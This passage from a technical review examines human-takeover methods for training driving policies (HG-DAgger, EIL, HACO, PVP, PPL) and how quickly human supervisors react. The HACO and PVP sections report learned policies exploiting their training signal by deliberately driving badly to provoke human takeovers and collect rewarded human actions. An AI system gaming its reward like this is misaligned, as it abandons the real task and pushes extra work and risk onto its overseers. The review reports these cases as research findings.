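| Implied distance | 1.03 km | 0.98 km | not computable from zero events |
| Bhattacharyya distance from human steering | 0.1173 | 0.1057 | 0.0834 |

Since the number of samples was the same, the HG-DAgger training presumably also covered about a kilometer and some 33 obstacles. At 4 to 5 meters per second, the car's starting speeds in a separate simulation test, this would take about four minutes and yield 20 to 25 samples per second. If DAgger chose randomly between the expert and the novice at every sample, the average stretch of expert control in the fifth round lasted less than a tenth of a second.

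A kilometer without a collision is weak evidence of safety. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report on how far autonomous vehicles must drive to demonstrate their reliability, use the formula

$$C = 1 - R^n$$

where $n$ is the number of failure-free units of distance, $R$ is the probability of getting through one unit without a failure, and $C$ is the confidence that the true reliability is at least $R$. With $n = 1{,}000$ meters and 95% confidence, $R$ is 0.997. HG-DAgger's true collision rate could therefore be as high as 3 per kilometer, about three times the rate observed for either of the other methods. Showing that it was below DAgger's observed rate would take nearly 3 kilometers without a collision. Even that would treat DAgger's rate as known, when a single collision in 0.98 kilometers is consistent with anything from 0.03 to 5.7 per kilometer.

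Another approach is to calculate the probability that the method with the worse result is actually better. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) does this for two policies in a pancake task. One succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and the other in 11 of 17, which left an 11% chance that the second was better. A similar calculation for the car gives a 25% chance that DAgger's true collision rate is lower than HG-DAgger's, and the same chance for departures. This calculation treats all event rates as equally likely beforehand and the distances as equal.

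By the same calculation, the six departures under cloning imply less than a 1% chance that cloning's true departure rate is lower than HG-DAgger's. But this assumes that the six were independent, and they may not have been if the novice failed repeatedly at the same kind of spot in the five layouts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that shared set-ups and continuous operation can make robot trials correlated. Even if the difference is real, it shows only that HG-DAgger beat cloning, not whether giving the expert sole control is better than DAgger's coin toss.

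Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the small amount of vehicle data limits the statistical significance of their results, which they say mainly suggest that the method is worth testing further on real vehicles. To detect a drop in collisions from 1 to 0.5 per kilometer with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, each novice would have to drive about 47 kilometers, far more than in these experiments.

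Small samples are still common in robot learning. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. Testing both policies under matched conditions reduces the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that detecting a difference of 20 percentage points takes 57 matched pairs. Kelly and colleagues matched the conditions, but used only five layouts on the car and eight in simulation. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) offers a test that lets researchers add trials until the evidence is sufficient, without raising the risk of a false positive. It needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests, but a comparison of one collision with none would still be inconclusive.

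The last row of the table compares how often the novice and the human used each steering angle. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of time that the two spent at angle $i$, the usual definition of Bhattacharyya distance is

$$D = -\ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

The sum is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. HG-DAgger's distance is 21.1% smaller than DAgger's, which Kelly and colleagues take as a sign of more human-like driving. However, the corresponding sums differ little, at 0.89 for cloning, 0.90 for DAgger and 0.92 for HG-DAgger. The measure also doesn't account for when the car steers. A novice that used the same angles as the human in the same proportions, but at the wrong moments, would hit the obstacles and still get a perfect distance of zero.

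The recorded paths provide some further support. HG-DAgger's novice stayed farther from the edge of the road than DAgger's, while the novice trained by behavioral cloning left the road. The paths have gaps because the researchers had to stop the car when pedestrians or other vehicles entered the test area.

### The experts and the labeling interface

Kelly and colleagues don't state how many people served as experts, or whether the same person taught all three novices. This matters because people steer differently. Some of Schrum and colleagues' participants turned the wheel too far and others not far enough, and some responded early and others late. A driver with quick reactions might make HG-DAgger look better than an average driver would. If one person taught all three novices in sequence, practice could also favor the last one.

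The paper also leaves out how the expert provided labels for DAgger. The car's separate steering wheel would have let a person steer continuously while the software decided which commands to execute, and the paper's discussion of lag implies something like this. But the paper doesn't say whether the expert could tell who was in control, or whether the wheel moved with the car's steering. Both could affect the quality of the labels and therefore the size of HG-DAgger's advantage.

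Kelly and colleagues also did not test HG-DAgger's changes to DAgger separately. To isolate the effect of uninterrupted control, a program could switch control at random but in stretches of several seconds, giving the expert time to feel the car respond without choosing when to take over. If most of HG-DAgger's advantage remained, the longer stretches would explain it, but if the advantage vanished, the expert's choice of when to take over would probably matter more.

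### Testing the doubt threshold

Kelly and colleagues also tested whether $\tau$, the doubt threshold learned from the takeovers, separates safe states from dangerous ones. In simulation, they started the trained novice from states inside the estimated permitted set (doubt at or below $\tau$) and from states outside it.

| Starting state | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average departure |
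|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the estimated permitted set | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.63 s |
| Outside it | 7.533 | 12.092 | 3.74 s |

Collisions were about 12 times rarer and departures about 20 times rarer when the novice started inside the set. Kelly and colleagues give no event counts. If the rates are total events divided by total distance, the smallest whole numbers that match the second row are 38 collisions and 61 departures in 5.0 kilometers. Over a similar distance, the first row would correspond to three collisions and three departures. With those counts, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the exact ratios would depend heavily on the few events in the first row.

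The meaning of this difference is less clear because of how they chose the starting states. To avoid comparing ordinary situations with absurdly dangerous ones, they limited both groups to states they considered conservative, with a heading within 15 degrees of straight ahead and a speed of 4 to 5 meters per second. But the car could start up to 6 meters to either side of the center line, and the road extends only 3 meters each way. If the printed range is correct, half of it lies off the road. The novice's training data would contain few such positions, so doubt there would probably be high and many of these starts would fall outside the permitted set. The test would then partly compare starts on the road with starts off it, which are easy to tell apart.

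Another printed condition looks like a mistake, possibly a reversed inequality. It requires the next obstacle in each lane to be less than 8 meters ahead. The obstacle spacing used in training makes this impossible in both lanes at once, and the condition would hardly be conservative even if it could be met.

The second test used a novice trained on the real car and produced risk maps of the area around the car. Kelly and colleagues calculated doubt at points along the arcs the car would follow at constant steering angles, and interpolated between them. They labeled a pixel safe if its doubt was at or below the threshold. They compared the map with the actual layout, in which every pixel was either free road or "occupied", meaning off the road or inside an obstacle. Such maps are easy to make for this novice because its seven inputs can be calculated from the geometry at any position, whereas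 a novice that used a camera would need an image from every position.

For one layout, they compared $\tau$ with a threshold three times as high and one a third as high. The map for $\tau$ roughly matched the road. The higher threshold marked dangerous areas as safe, and the lower one marked much of the free road as dangerous. They then varied the threshold over 40 random layouts and measured the maps with several scores, including balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of free pixels and the share of occupied pixels classified correctly, and it is useful when one class is much larger. If 80% of the pixels are occupied, a map that marks everything as dangerous classifies 80% of the pixels correctly, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. The learned $\tau$ was close to the best possible threshold on every score.

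This is better evidence for the threshold than the starting-state test, since $\tau$ came from the expert's takeovers, not the maps. But this evidence comes from one learned value, and the 40 layouts don't show whether another expert's takeovers would have produced an equally good one. The maps also measure only whether a position is free, which is easier to determine than whether it is dangerous. Kelly and colleagues note that some free positions are so close to an obstacle that a collision is inevitable, but a correct map, by their definition, marks those positions as safe.

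## Takeover learning in later driving research

HG-DAgger learns only from the expert's corrections, but the timing of a takeover also helps show which of the novice's actions were good or bad. The last few led somewhere the expert didn't like, while the earlier ones were presumably acceptable. Several later driving methods keep the human takeover and also learn from its timing. Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a full-sized car, whereas the later methods were tested on a one-tenth-scale car and in simulators, usually with real people supervising, and never on public roads.

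### Penalizing the steps before a takeover

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). If the novice drives for 40 steps and the expert then takes over for 15, HG-DAgger would keep only the expert's 15 steps, while EIL keeps all 55. EIL marks the first 25 steps as good enough, because the expert did not intervene, and the 15 steps just before the takeover as bad. It treats the expert's 15 steps as examples to imitate. The 15-step window before the takeover comes from the experiments, where it corresponds to about 3 meters and to how far ahead the car's planner looked.

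The novice in these experiments chose among 64 short preset maneuvers. It calculated a cost $Q_\theta(s,a)$ for each one from features such as its curvature and its distance to the nearest obstacle, and picked the cheapest. Training penalizes the novice in three cases:

$$\ell_{\text{good}} = \max(0,\, Q_\theta(s,a)), \qquad \ell_{\text{bad}} = \max(0,\, -Q_\theta(s,a))$$

$$\ell_{\text{expert}} = \sum_{a'} \max(0,\, Q_\theta(s,a_{\text{expert}}) - Q_\theta(s,a'))$$

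The cost function should assign negative values to acceptable driving, positive values to driving that led to a takeover, and a lower value to the expert's maneuver than to any alternative. Expressed in this framework, HG-DAgger uses only the last condition, through $\ell_{\text{expert}}$.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the paper, gives an example in which that isn't enough. At a fork, the novice can go left into trouble or right to safety. Whenever it goes left, the expert takes over and demonstrates the way out, so the corrections cover the way out but not the fork. A novice could match every correction by always going left and then recovering perfectly, but the expert would still have to step in on every drive. EIL marks the left turn as bad, so this novice would have a high loss.

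The example assumes that the novice learns only from corrections. HG-DAgger also keeps its initial demonstrations in the training data, and these would normally show the expert going right at the fork. The problem is therefore less serious in practice than in the example, though the demonstrations may have little influence once many corrections have accumulated.

EIL also recovers the kind of guarantee that HG-DAgger lost. After enough rounds, at least one of the novices will have a low average loss on the states it visits itself, if some policy in the available class fits all the collected data well. For HG-DAgger, the same argument covers only how well the novice imitates recoveries, not how often it needs one. The guarantee assumes that the expert takes over as soon as the novice leaves the acceptable region. In the conference's published reviews of the paper by Spencer, Choudhury and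 colleagues, one reviewer doubted that real people would do this, because they are inconsistent and their standards shift as the novice improves. Another pointed out that the requirements in $\ell_{\text{expert}}$ conflict if the expert sometimes chooses different actions in the same state.

### A minute of expert control on a scale car

The real-world test used MuSHR, a one-tenth-scale car with a laser scanner and an onboard computer. A human expert could override the car and then hand back control. The software matched the expert's driving to the most similar of the 64 maneuvers. The car practiced a sharp right turn in 70-step rollouts, starting from deliberately bad settings and one full demonstration.

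| | Cloning | HG-DAgger | EIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert samples until the novice stopped colliding | over 1,680 | 223 | 311 | – |
| Total samples until then | over 1,680 | 560 | 1,120 | – |
| Jerkiness of steering after 24 rounds | 0.0090 | 0.0217 | 0.0135 | 0.0114 |
| Average distance from obstacles | 0.341 m | 0.437 m | 0.396 m | 0.675 m |

Spencer and colleagues equate a few hundred samples with about one minute of expert control. At that rate, the expert supervised EIL for three to four minutes, not counting time spent resetting the car between rollouts.

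HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions in 8 rollouts, compared with 16 for EIL, and kept farther from obstacles. EIL drove more smoothly, while the HG-DAgger novice wove from side to side. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to training data that consist mostly of abrupt recoveries, which is plausible because a person who takes over near a wall steers abruptly. However, smoothness alone is a poor measure of driving, because the cloned novice was the smoothest of all, including the human, but never learned to make the turn without colliding.

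One reviewer considered the comparison unfair because HG-DAgger had received half as many samples. The published table partly addresses this objection, since it gives jerkiness after 24 rounds for each method. The data still come from a single corner and one expert, whom the researchers had trained to intervene consistently.

In simulation, Spencer and colleagues used a program as the expert so they could vary how strict it was. A very strict expert took over so early that the novice rarely made an instructive mistake, and a very lenient one hardly corrected anything. An intermediate threshold worked best. In another test, the novice learned a car-racing game from its images, with a neural network as the expert. This network often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so it took over inconsistently. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first and then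 stopped improving. The researchers suggest that an inexperienced human supervisor might have a similar effect, but they did not test one.

### HACO: turning takeovers into values

Bolei Zhou's research group extended the idea using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. Reinforcement learning algorithms often estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Higher values are better here, unlike in EIL, where $Q$ was a cost. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) describes Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), which has no reward and derives its values from takeovers instead.

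At each step of a takeover, the system records both the person's action $a_h$ and the action $a_n$ that the novice would have taken. Training raises the value of $a_h$ and lowers that of $a_n$. It then passes these values back to earlier steps, including those where the novice was driving. The policy maximizes

$$Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi) - Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy, which measures how varied its actions are. The entropy term encourages the novice to explore whatever the person permits. $Q^{\text{int}}$ is the expected future cost of takeovers.

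Without $Q^{\text{int}}$, the novice drove straight for the edge of the road, because human actions have high values and it could get more of them by forcing the person to take over as often as possible. In testing, where nobody took over, it never reached its destination. Li and colleagues then tried a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover, and the novice stayed at the starting point. They attribute this to timing, since the novice may already be correcting its mistake when a person steps in, and a fixed penalty then discourages the correction.

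HACO therefore bases the cost on how much the two actions differ in direction, and charges it only at the first step of each takeover:

$$C(s,a_n) = 1 - \frac{a_n^{\top}a_h}{\|a_n\|\,\|a_h\|}$$

An action consists of steering and acceleration, with negative acceleration for braking. If the novice chooses $(0.2,\ 0.8)$ and the person chooses $(0.2,\ -0.8)$, they steer identically, but the novice accelerates while the person brakes, and the cost is 1.88 out of a possible 2. If the novice chooses $(0,\ -0.1)$ and the person chooses $(0,\ -1)$, the cost is zero, because both brake and the formula doesn't account for how hard. Braking far too gently can be just as dangerous as not braking, so in such cases the novice has to learn from the values alone.

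The experiments took place in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates road layouts with traffic, cones and other obstacles. The novice trained on 50 scenes and was tested on 50 others. A person with a steering wheel and pedals took over by pressing a paddle beside the wheel. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, of which the person drove 8,316, or about 14 minutes. Afterwards the novice reached its destination on 83% of test drives, averaged over three training runs. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used a hand-written reward and reached 82% after a million steps. It had about 2,770 collisions during training, compared with 30 for HACO.

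Success here means reaching the destination, even if the car hits something. The HACO novice still had 0.79 collisions per test drive, about five times the human rate of 0.16. It also drove slowly and yielded often. Li and colleagues explain that people tend to rescue a car by slowing it down, so slowing down is much of what the novice sees them do.

The HACO experiments also compared two styles of takeover. Frequent short takeovers gave the 83% success rate, while fewer, longer ones gave 40%. This seems to conflict with HG-DAgger's argument that experts need long stretches of control. But in HACO only the first step of a takeover incurs the intervention cost, so more takeovers provide more of this training signal. The result may therefore reflect HACO's design more than the quality of people's driving. The experiment with long takeovers also appears to have been run only once.

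In CARLA, another driving simulator, HACO learned to drive from a bird's-eye view in 10 minutes and 8,000 steps. It succeeded on 35% of drives in an unfamiliar town, as did a reinforcement learning policy trained for 500,000 steps, but HACO had about a seventh as many collisions and other violations.

### Proxy Value Propagation

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, simplified the scheme. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) has no separate cost for takeovers. It sets the value of the person's action to $+1$ and that of the novice's overridden action to $-1$:

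$$J^{\text{PV}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|Q(s,a_h) - 1|^2 + |Q(s,a_n) + 1|^2\,\right]$$

A second term spreads these values to other steps by training the value of each action to match a slightly reduced version of the best value available in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \approx \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.99, an action ten steps before a human action with a value of 1 has a value of about 0.90. Without this spreading of values to earlier actions, the success rate in MetaDrive fell from 86% to 22%.

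In the state where a takeover begins, the best action is the person's, with a value of 1. Because PVP uses the maximum, the novice's previous action, which led into that state, should have a value of 0.99, whereas EIL would mark it as bad. PVP therefore treats a dangerous state as nearly harmless as long as there is a good way out of it. In practice, the penalty may spread back for a while, because the version for continuous steering replaces the true maximum with the value of the novice's current choice, which is low until the novice learns the person's response.

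Peng and colleagues tried training the novice with rewards in preliminary experiments, and it learned nothing. Suppose the novice receives a reward of $+1$ for every human action and $-1$ for every overridden one. The algorithm can use a reward only if there is a record of what happened next, and an overridden action has no such record because it was never carried out. That leaves only the positive rewards, and the novice can collect the most of these by misbehaving until the person takes over. Li and colleagues found the same exploit when they removed the penalty for takeovers.

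Two practical changes also helped. Human data becomes scarcer as the novice improves, and early novices sometimes forgot how to pull away from a standstill, even after several demonstrations, because pulling away takes only a moment. PVP therefore draws half of every training batch from human driving. Peng and colleagues also removed random variation from the novice's actions, after participants reported that a jittery car was tiring to monitor and hard to correct when it suddenly swerved.

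People supervised PVP with a gamepad, a keyboard or a steering wheel, and took over by holding down a button. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, the novice learned its driving task in 16 minutes, with 1,200 human steps out of 20,000. The table compares PVP with other takeover methods, including Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), Mandlekar and colleagues' method, which gives corrections extra weight.

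| | MetaDrive with keyboard: human steps | Success | CARLA: human steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 of 51,000 | 4.5% | 6,800 of 24,000 | 47% |
| IWR | 35,800 of 45,000 | 46.5% | 5,700 of 24,000 | 60% |
| HACO | 19,200 of 40,000 | 13.9% | 4,800 of 24,000 | 40% |
| PVP | 14,600 of 40,000 | 85.7% | 6,600 of 24,000 | 73% |

In a questionnaire, participants rated how well each novice did its task on a scale up to 5. HG-DAgger scored 2.2 and PVP 4.8. On a stress scale where higher means less stressful, HG-DAgger scored 3.2, IWR 4.5 and PVP 4.7.

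Zhou's group has also adapted the method to physical robots. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) presents PVP4Real, a version that combines imitation and reinforcement learning. It learns online from a person's takeovers, without a reward or pretraining.

### How much the low HG-DAgger scores mean

An HG-DAgger novice that succeeds on 4.5% of drives hardly works, and Li and colleagues had found a similar rate, 4%. These results are hard to reconcile with the real-car tests by Kelly and colleagues or with the scale car, where HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions.

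Li and colleagues blame how the data was weighted. In their experiment, HG-DAgger started from about 36,000 steps of human demonstrations, and the comparatively few corrections made little difference. The results for IWR, 64% in their experiment and 46.5% in the later one, support this explanation. But IWR also keeps the robot samples that HG-DAgger discards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting.

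HG-DAgger also seems to need a reasonably competent novice to begin with. Behavioral cloning in MetaDrive succeeded on 1% of drives in one study and 7% in the other. HG-DAgger records the expert only when something has gone wrong, so a novice that can't do ordinary driving has little opportunity to learn it. In CARLA, cloning reached 20%, and HG-DAgger reached 47%, which was not far behind the other methods. Kelly and colleagues started with a reasonably competent novice, and its input was only seven numbers, while MetaDrive's observations include 240 distance readings.

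The exact figures also deserve some caution. Each of the two studies appears to have trained HG-DAgger only once in MetaDrive, with one person. HACO's own success rate fell from 83% in the study that introduced it to 13.9% in the PVP study, where the person used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel. The keyboard may be part of the reason, because keys tend to produce abrupt commands, and Peng and colleagues found that value estimates with no upper limit, like HACO's, make the novice pick up people's most extreme actions. Whatever the cause, a method whose results can change this much needs more than one run. Peng and colleagues also report the best version of the novice from each training run, which makes every method look somewhat better than it is.

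The comparison of human effort is uncertain as well. HG-DAgger's 39,000 human steps seem to include 30,000 steps of initial demonstrations, which PVP doesn't need. If so, people drove for 9,000 of the remaining 21,000 steps, or 43%, compared with 37% for PVP. PVP would still require less human driving overall, but mostly because it doesn't need the demonstrations.

### Preferences about states the car never reached

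PVP learns from the states where a person takes over. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) introduces PPL, in which the novice also learns about the states it would have reached if nobody had intervened. PPL predicts where the car will go if it repeats its current action for the next $H$ steps, and shows the person this path on the screen. If the path ends in a crash, the person can take over before the car is in danger.

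Early takeovers are safer, but they create a problem for training. The corrections now begin in states that are still safe, so the novice never sees how to act close to an obstacle, where it might end up when it drives alone. PPL fills this gap with predicted states. Suppose the novice is heading straight for a parked car and the person steers left. For each of the first $L$ points along the predicted path, PPL adds a record that in this state, "left" is better than "straight". The method trains on these preferences with the loss

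$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(a^+|s) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(a^-|s)\big)\right]$$

where $a^+$ is the person's action, $a^-$ is the novice's, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the novice considers "straight" three times as likely as "left" and $\beta$ is 1, the loss is 1.39. If it considers "left" three times as likely, the loss is 0.29. PPL adds an ordinary cloning loss on the person's recorded actions. The preference loss is closely related to methods that train language models on people's choices between two answers.

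The person chose "left" in the current state, so that preference may be wrong in the predicted ones. Just behind the parked car, for example, a gentle left turn may no longer be enough, and an expert would brake. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the novice can fall short of the human. The bound includes terms for the mismatch between the states in the preference data and those the novice visits, for preferences that are wrong because the person would have acted differently, and for imperfect training. A small $L$ leaves out many dangerous states, while a large $L$ adds more wrong preferences, so the best value lies in between and depends on how quickly the right action changes along the path.

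EIL uses what the novice did before a takeover, which requires guessing how many of those steps were bad. PPL instead uses what the novice would have gone on to do without the takeover, and the guess is about how long the person's action would have remained right.

Cai and colleagues tested PPL in MetaDrive and on simulated robot arms, with both neural networks and people as experts. They report that it learned much faster than PVP and needed fewer demonstrations. Some of the benefit with human experts could come from the display, which spares people from guessing where the car is going. HG-DAgger could use the same display without changing its training.

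### Several experts, and experts that are programs

All of these methods assume that the expert is worth imitating. Peng and colleagues state this assumption and note that poor human driving damages the result. *MEGA-DAgger* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covers learning from multiple imperfect experts, applied to autonomous racing. Takeovers are harder to interpret with more than one expert. If one expert tolerates a fast line through a corner and another takes over there, the same driving counts as both acceptable and bad. The experts' corrections may also conflict, such as when they overtake on different sides.

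*A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing* (2022) compares cloning, DAgger, HG-DAgger and EIL in a simulator for small race cars, with a standard path-following program as the expert instead of a human. The program receives the car's exact position and heading, while the novice gets only laser distance readings. Both compute an action at every step, and thresholds on speed and steering determine when the program takes over, which resembles SafeDAgger's discrepancy rule more than a human gate. Unlike a human, the program has no fatigue or reaction delay, so the results are informative about the training methods but not about human supervision.

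### Takeovers for end-to-end driving

More recent work applies takeovers to end-to-end policies, which plan directly from sensor data. *TakeAD* (2025) starts with a policy pretrained on expert demonstrations and improves it over five rounds. In each round, the current policy drives and the system collects data from expert takeovers. Training then has two stages. The first is DAgger-style imitation on the original demonstrations and the takeovers from all rounds so far. The second is preference optimization, which uses only the current round's takeovers and trains the policy to favor the expert's driving over its own.

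This division makes sense because an expert's correction remains a good example however old it is, while a preference is useful only if the policy might still make the rejected choice. By the fifth round, the retrained policy has probably stopped making many of the mistakes that led to takeovers in the first round. HACO, in contrast, kept all its experience in one collection.

The five rounds produced 8,596, 6,106, 5,799, 6,395 and 6,078 samples. If each round covered a similar amount of driving, the need for takeovers fell by 29% after the first round and then hardly changed. The policy could still have improved in later rounds, for example if the remaining takeovers happened in harder situations, but the amount of takeover data alone would not show this.

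## Whether a human can take over in time

In a footnote to their paper, Kelly and colleagues exclude real-world domains where the expert can't quickly identify and react to unsafe situations. They don't say how quickly the expert must react, and they didn't measure their own expert's reaction time. Research on automated cars gives some idea of how long people take, and a recent experiment tested what happens to the novice when the expert is late.

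### What a delay costs

Before a correction takes effect, the expert has to notice the novice's mistake, decide that it is serious enough to act on, and move a hand or foot. The system then has to register the input, switch control and carry out the command. Reflexes account for only a small part of this delay. *At Human Speed* (2018), a paper on a game-playing program with humanlike reaction times, puts the average human reaction time to a visual stimulus at about 250 milliseconds. An expert supervising a car also has to judge whether it is making a mistake or taking an unusual line.

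The table shows how far a car travels during a reflex of 0.25 seconds and during a full delay of 2 seconds. The braking distances are for hard braking at 8 m/s².

| Speed | Distance in 0.25 s | Distance in 2 s | Braking distance | 2 s delay plus braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.25 m | 10 m | 1.6 m | 11.6 m |
| 30 m/s | 7.5 m | 60 m | 56 m | 116 m |

At 5 m/s, roughly the speed of HG-DAgger's simulated car, the car travels 10 meters during a 2-second delay, a third of the 30 meters between obstacles. If the novice should have started to change lanes 15 meters before an obstacle, the expert takes over with 5 meters left. At 30 m/s, the car travels 60 meters, twice the distance between obstacles, before the expert acts.

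Sideways drift leaves even less time. Suppose the car is in the middle of its 3-meter lane and the novice turns it 5 degrees toward the edge of the road. At 5 m/s, it drifts sideways at 0.44 m/s. The car is 1.5 meters wide, so its side crosses the edge after about 1.7 seconds, before an expert with a 2-second delay takes over. Kelly and colleagues count a road departure only when the car's center crosses, which takes 3.4 seconds, so their expert could be fairly slow and still prevent one. At 30 m/s, the center would cross in less than 0.6 seconds.

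### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), has the largest collection of takeover time measurements. It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants, who had to resume control after an alarm or a critical event on the road. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

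Much of this range reflects how much time people had. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, where a collision was at most 8 seconds away or participants were told to react as fast as possible, and 3.95 seconds in situations with low urgency. People with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust their posture first, so a long takeover time doesn't necessarily mean the driver couldn't have acted sooner.

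Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied unhurried takeovers. According to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, 26 people drove in a simulator at 70 miles an hour and needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. At that speed, a car travels about 60 meters in 1.9 seconds and about 800 meters in 25.7 seconds. Drivers with a secondary task took longer, and their times varied more. The researchers advised designing for the range of times instead of the average, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

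Takeovers in real cars are somewhat faster. A review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cites data on 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. Averages by manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. Because this differs from the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis, they warn about applying simulator results to real driving. The drivers and situations may also have differed, so the use of simulators may not explain the whole gap.

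Both reviews find that takeover times are skewed, with a minority of people taking much longer than average. Heavy traffic also slows takeovers. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues summarize, young drivers without a secondary task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. HG-DAgger's obstacles were stationary, so its expert had less to assess than a driver among moving cars.

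All of these times end when the driver first acts, which is commonly defined as a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. The car is still in danger at that point. Some of the studies in the meta-analysis found that people who had little time braked or steered quickly but hazardously. In HG-DAgger, such a response would go into the training data as an example to imitate.

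### Noticing without an alarm

In most takeover experiments, the driver gets a signal to take over. Of the 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected, 486 came from conditions with an alarm or some other takeover request. HG-DAgger has no such alarm, so the expert has to notice the novice's mistake unprompted.

How much an alert helps is uncertain. In experiments that directly compared driving with and without a takeover request, drivers who received one responded about 0.6 seconds sooner on average. In a newer analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, alerts were associated with a 64.7% shorter takeover time. By that estimate, a driver who takes 2 seconds with an alert would take 5.7 seconds without one.

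A simple comparison of averages even points the other way, with 2.40 seconds without a request and 2.75 seconds with one. But studies without requests mostly used simpler automation that required drivers to keep watching the road. The statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted separates some of these influences. For a driver who monitors the road in an urgent situation, without an audible or vibrating alert, a visual side task, anything in their hands or other traffic to consider, the model gives

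$$\ln(\text{takeover time}) = 1.062 - 0.466 = 0.596$$

which corresponds to 1.8 seconds. If the driver also has to take other road users into account, the result is 2.2 seconds. This is probably the closest match to HG-DAgger's expert that driving research offers, and it makes the 2-second delay in the examples above look reasonable.

HG-DAgger's expert has some advantages over this driver. Kelly and colleagues' expert took over by turning a steering wheel and probably kept their hands on or near it, whereas the meta-analysis excluded experiments that required a hand on the wheel. In one experiment, moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and understanding the request. The expert also gets plenty of practice. Drivers in the meta-analysis responded about a second faster the second time they took over, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request.

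The experiments, however, measured takeover time from an alarm or an event such as a car braking ahead. A novice's slow drift toward the edge of the road has no such starting point, and the expert may need several seconds to be sure that it won't correct itself. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the studies' averages leave out people who never responded. These failures to respond matter most for HG-DAgger, because an expert who misses a mistake neither protects the robot nor records a correction.

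### Attention over long sessions

As the novice improves, the expert has less to do. At 5 m/s, a novice that needs help once per kilometer requires a takeover every 200 seconds, while one that needs help once per 100 kilometers leaves the expert watching for about five and a half hours between takeovers. People who have been out of the control loop for a long time tend to lose track of the situation, and they also lose the benefit of recent practice.

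Takeover experiments tell us little about such long sessions. Zhang and colleagues could not analyze the effects of drowsiness or how long the automation had been driving, because many studies didn't report them. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers received a takeover request every 30 to 45 seconds, which left little time for their attention to wander. There is better evidence on the effects of things bored supervisors might do. Holding a device such as a phone delayed takeovers by 1.33 seconds on average, and having closed eyes beforehand delayed them by 1.19 seconds, although the second figure comes from only a few studies.

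Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, observed that people supervising a simulated car sometimes took over late. Sometimes the expert didn't react in time, and at other times they saw the car slowly going wrong but waited to see whether it would recover. Some took control too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues expect such delays to grow as the novice improves and its supervisor trusts it more, but they didn't measure this.

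### Experience and the choice to wait

The choice to wait may depend on what the supervisor knows about robots. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. They sorted the participants by their own accounts of their experience into 11 beginners, 11 intermediate users and 5 experienced users. (The study calls the beginners "novices", but they were people, not learned policies.)

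Each participant supervised the robot in four tunnels, where it would get stuck in a narrow passage or at a dead end, have trouble with a slope, or turn back into a tunnel it had already explored. Participants could watch its camera images and a map, and could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The robot's behavior was prerecorded, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened. Jiang and colleagues measured the time of each intervention relative to a planned failure, which they defined as the moment the robot had been stuck for 10 seconds.

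In pairwise comparisons, beginners intervened earlier than intermediate users (p = 0.0016) and experienced users (p = 0.0028). Overall, expertise significantly affected timing (F(2, 96) = 5.35, p = 0.006) and accounted for about 10% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between the tunnels.

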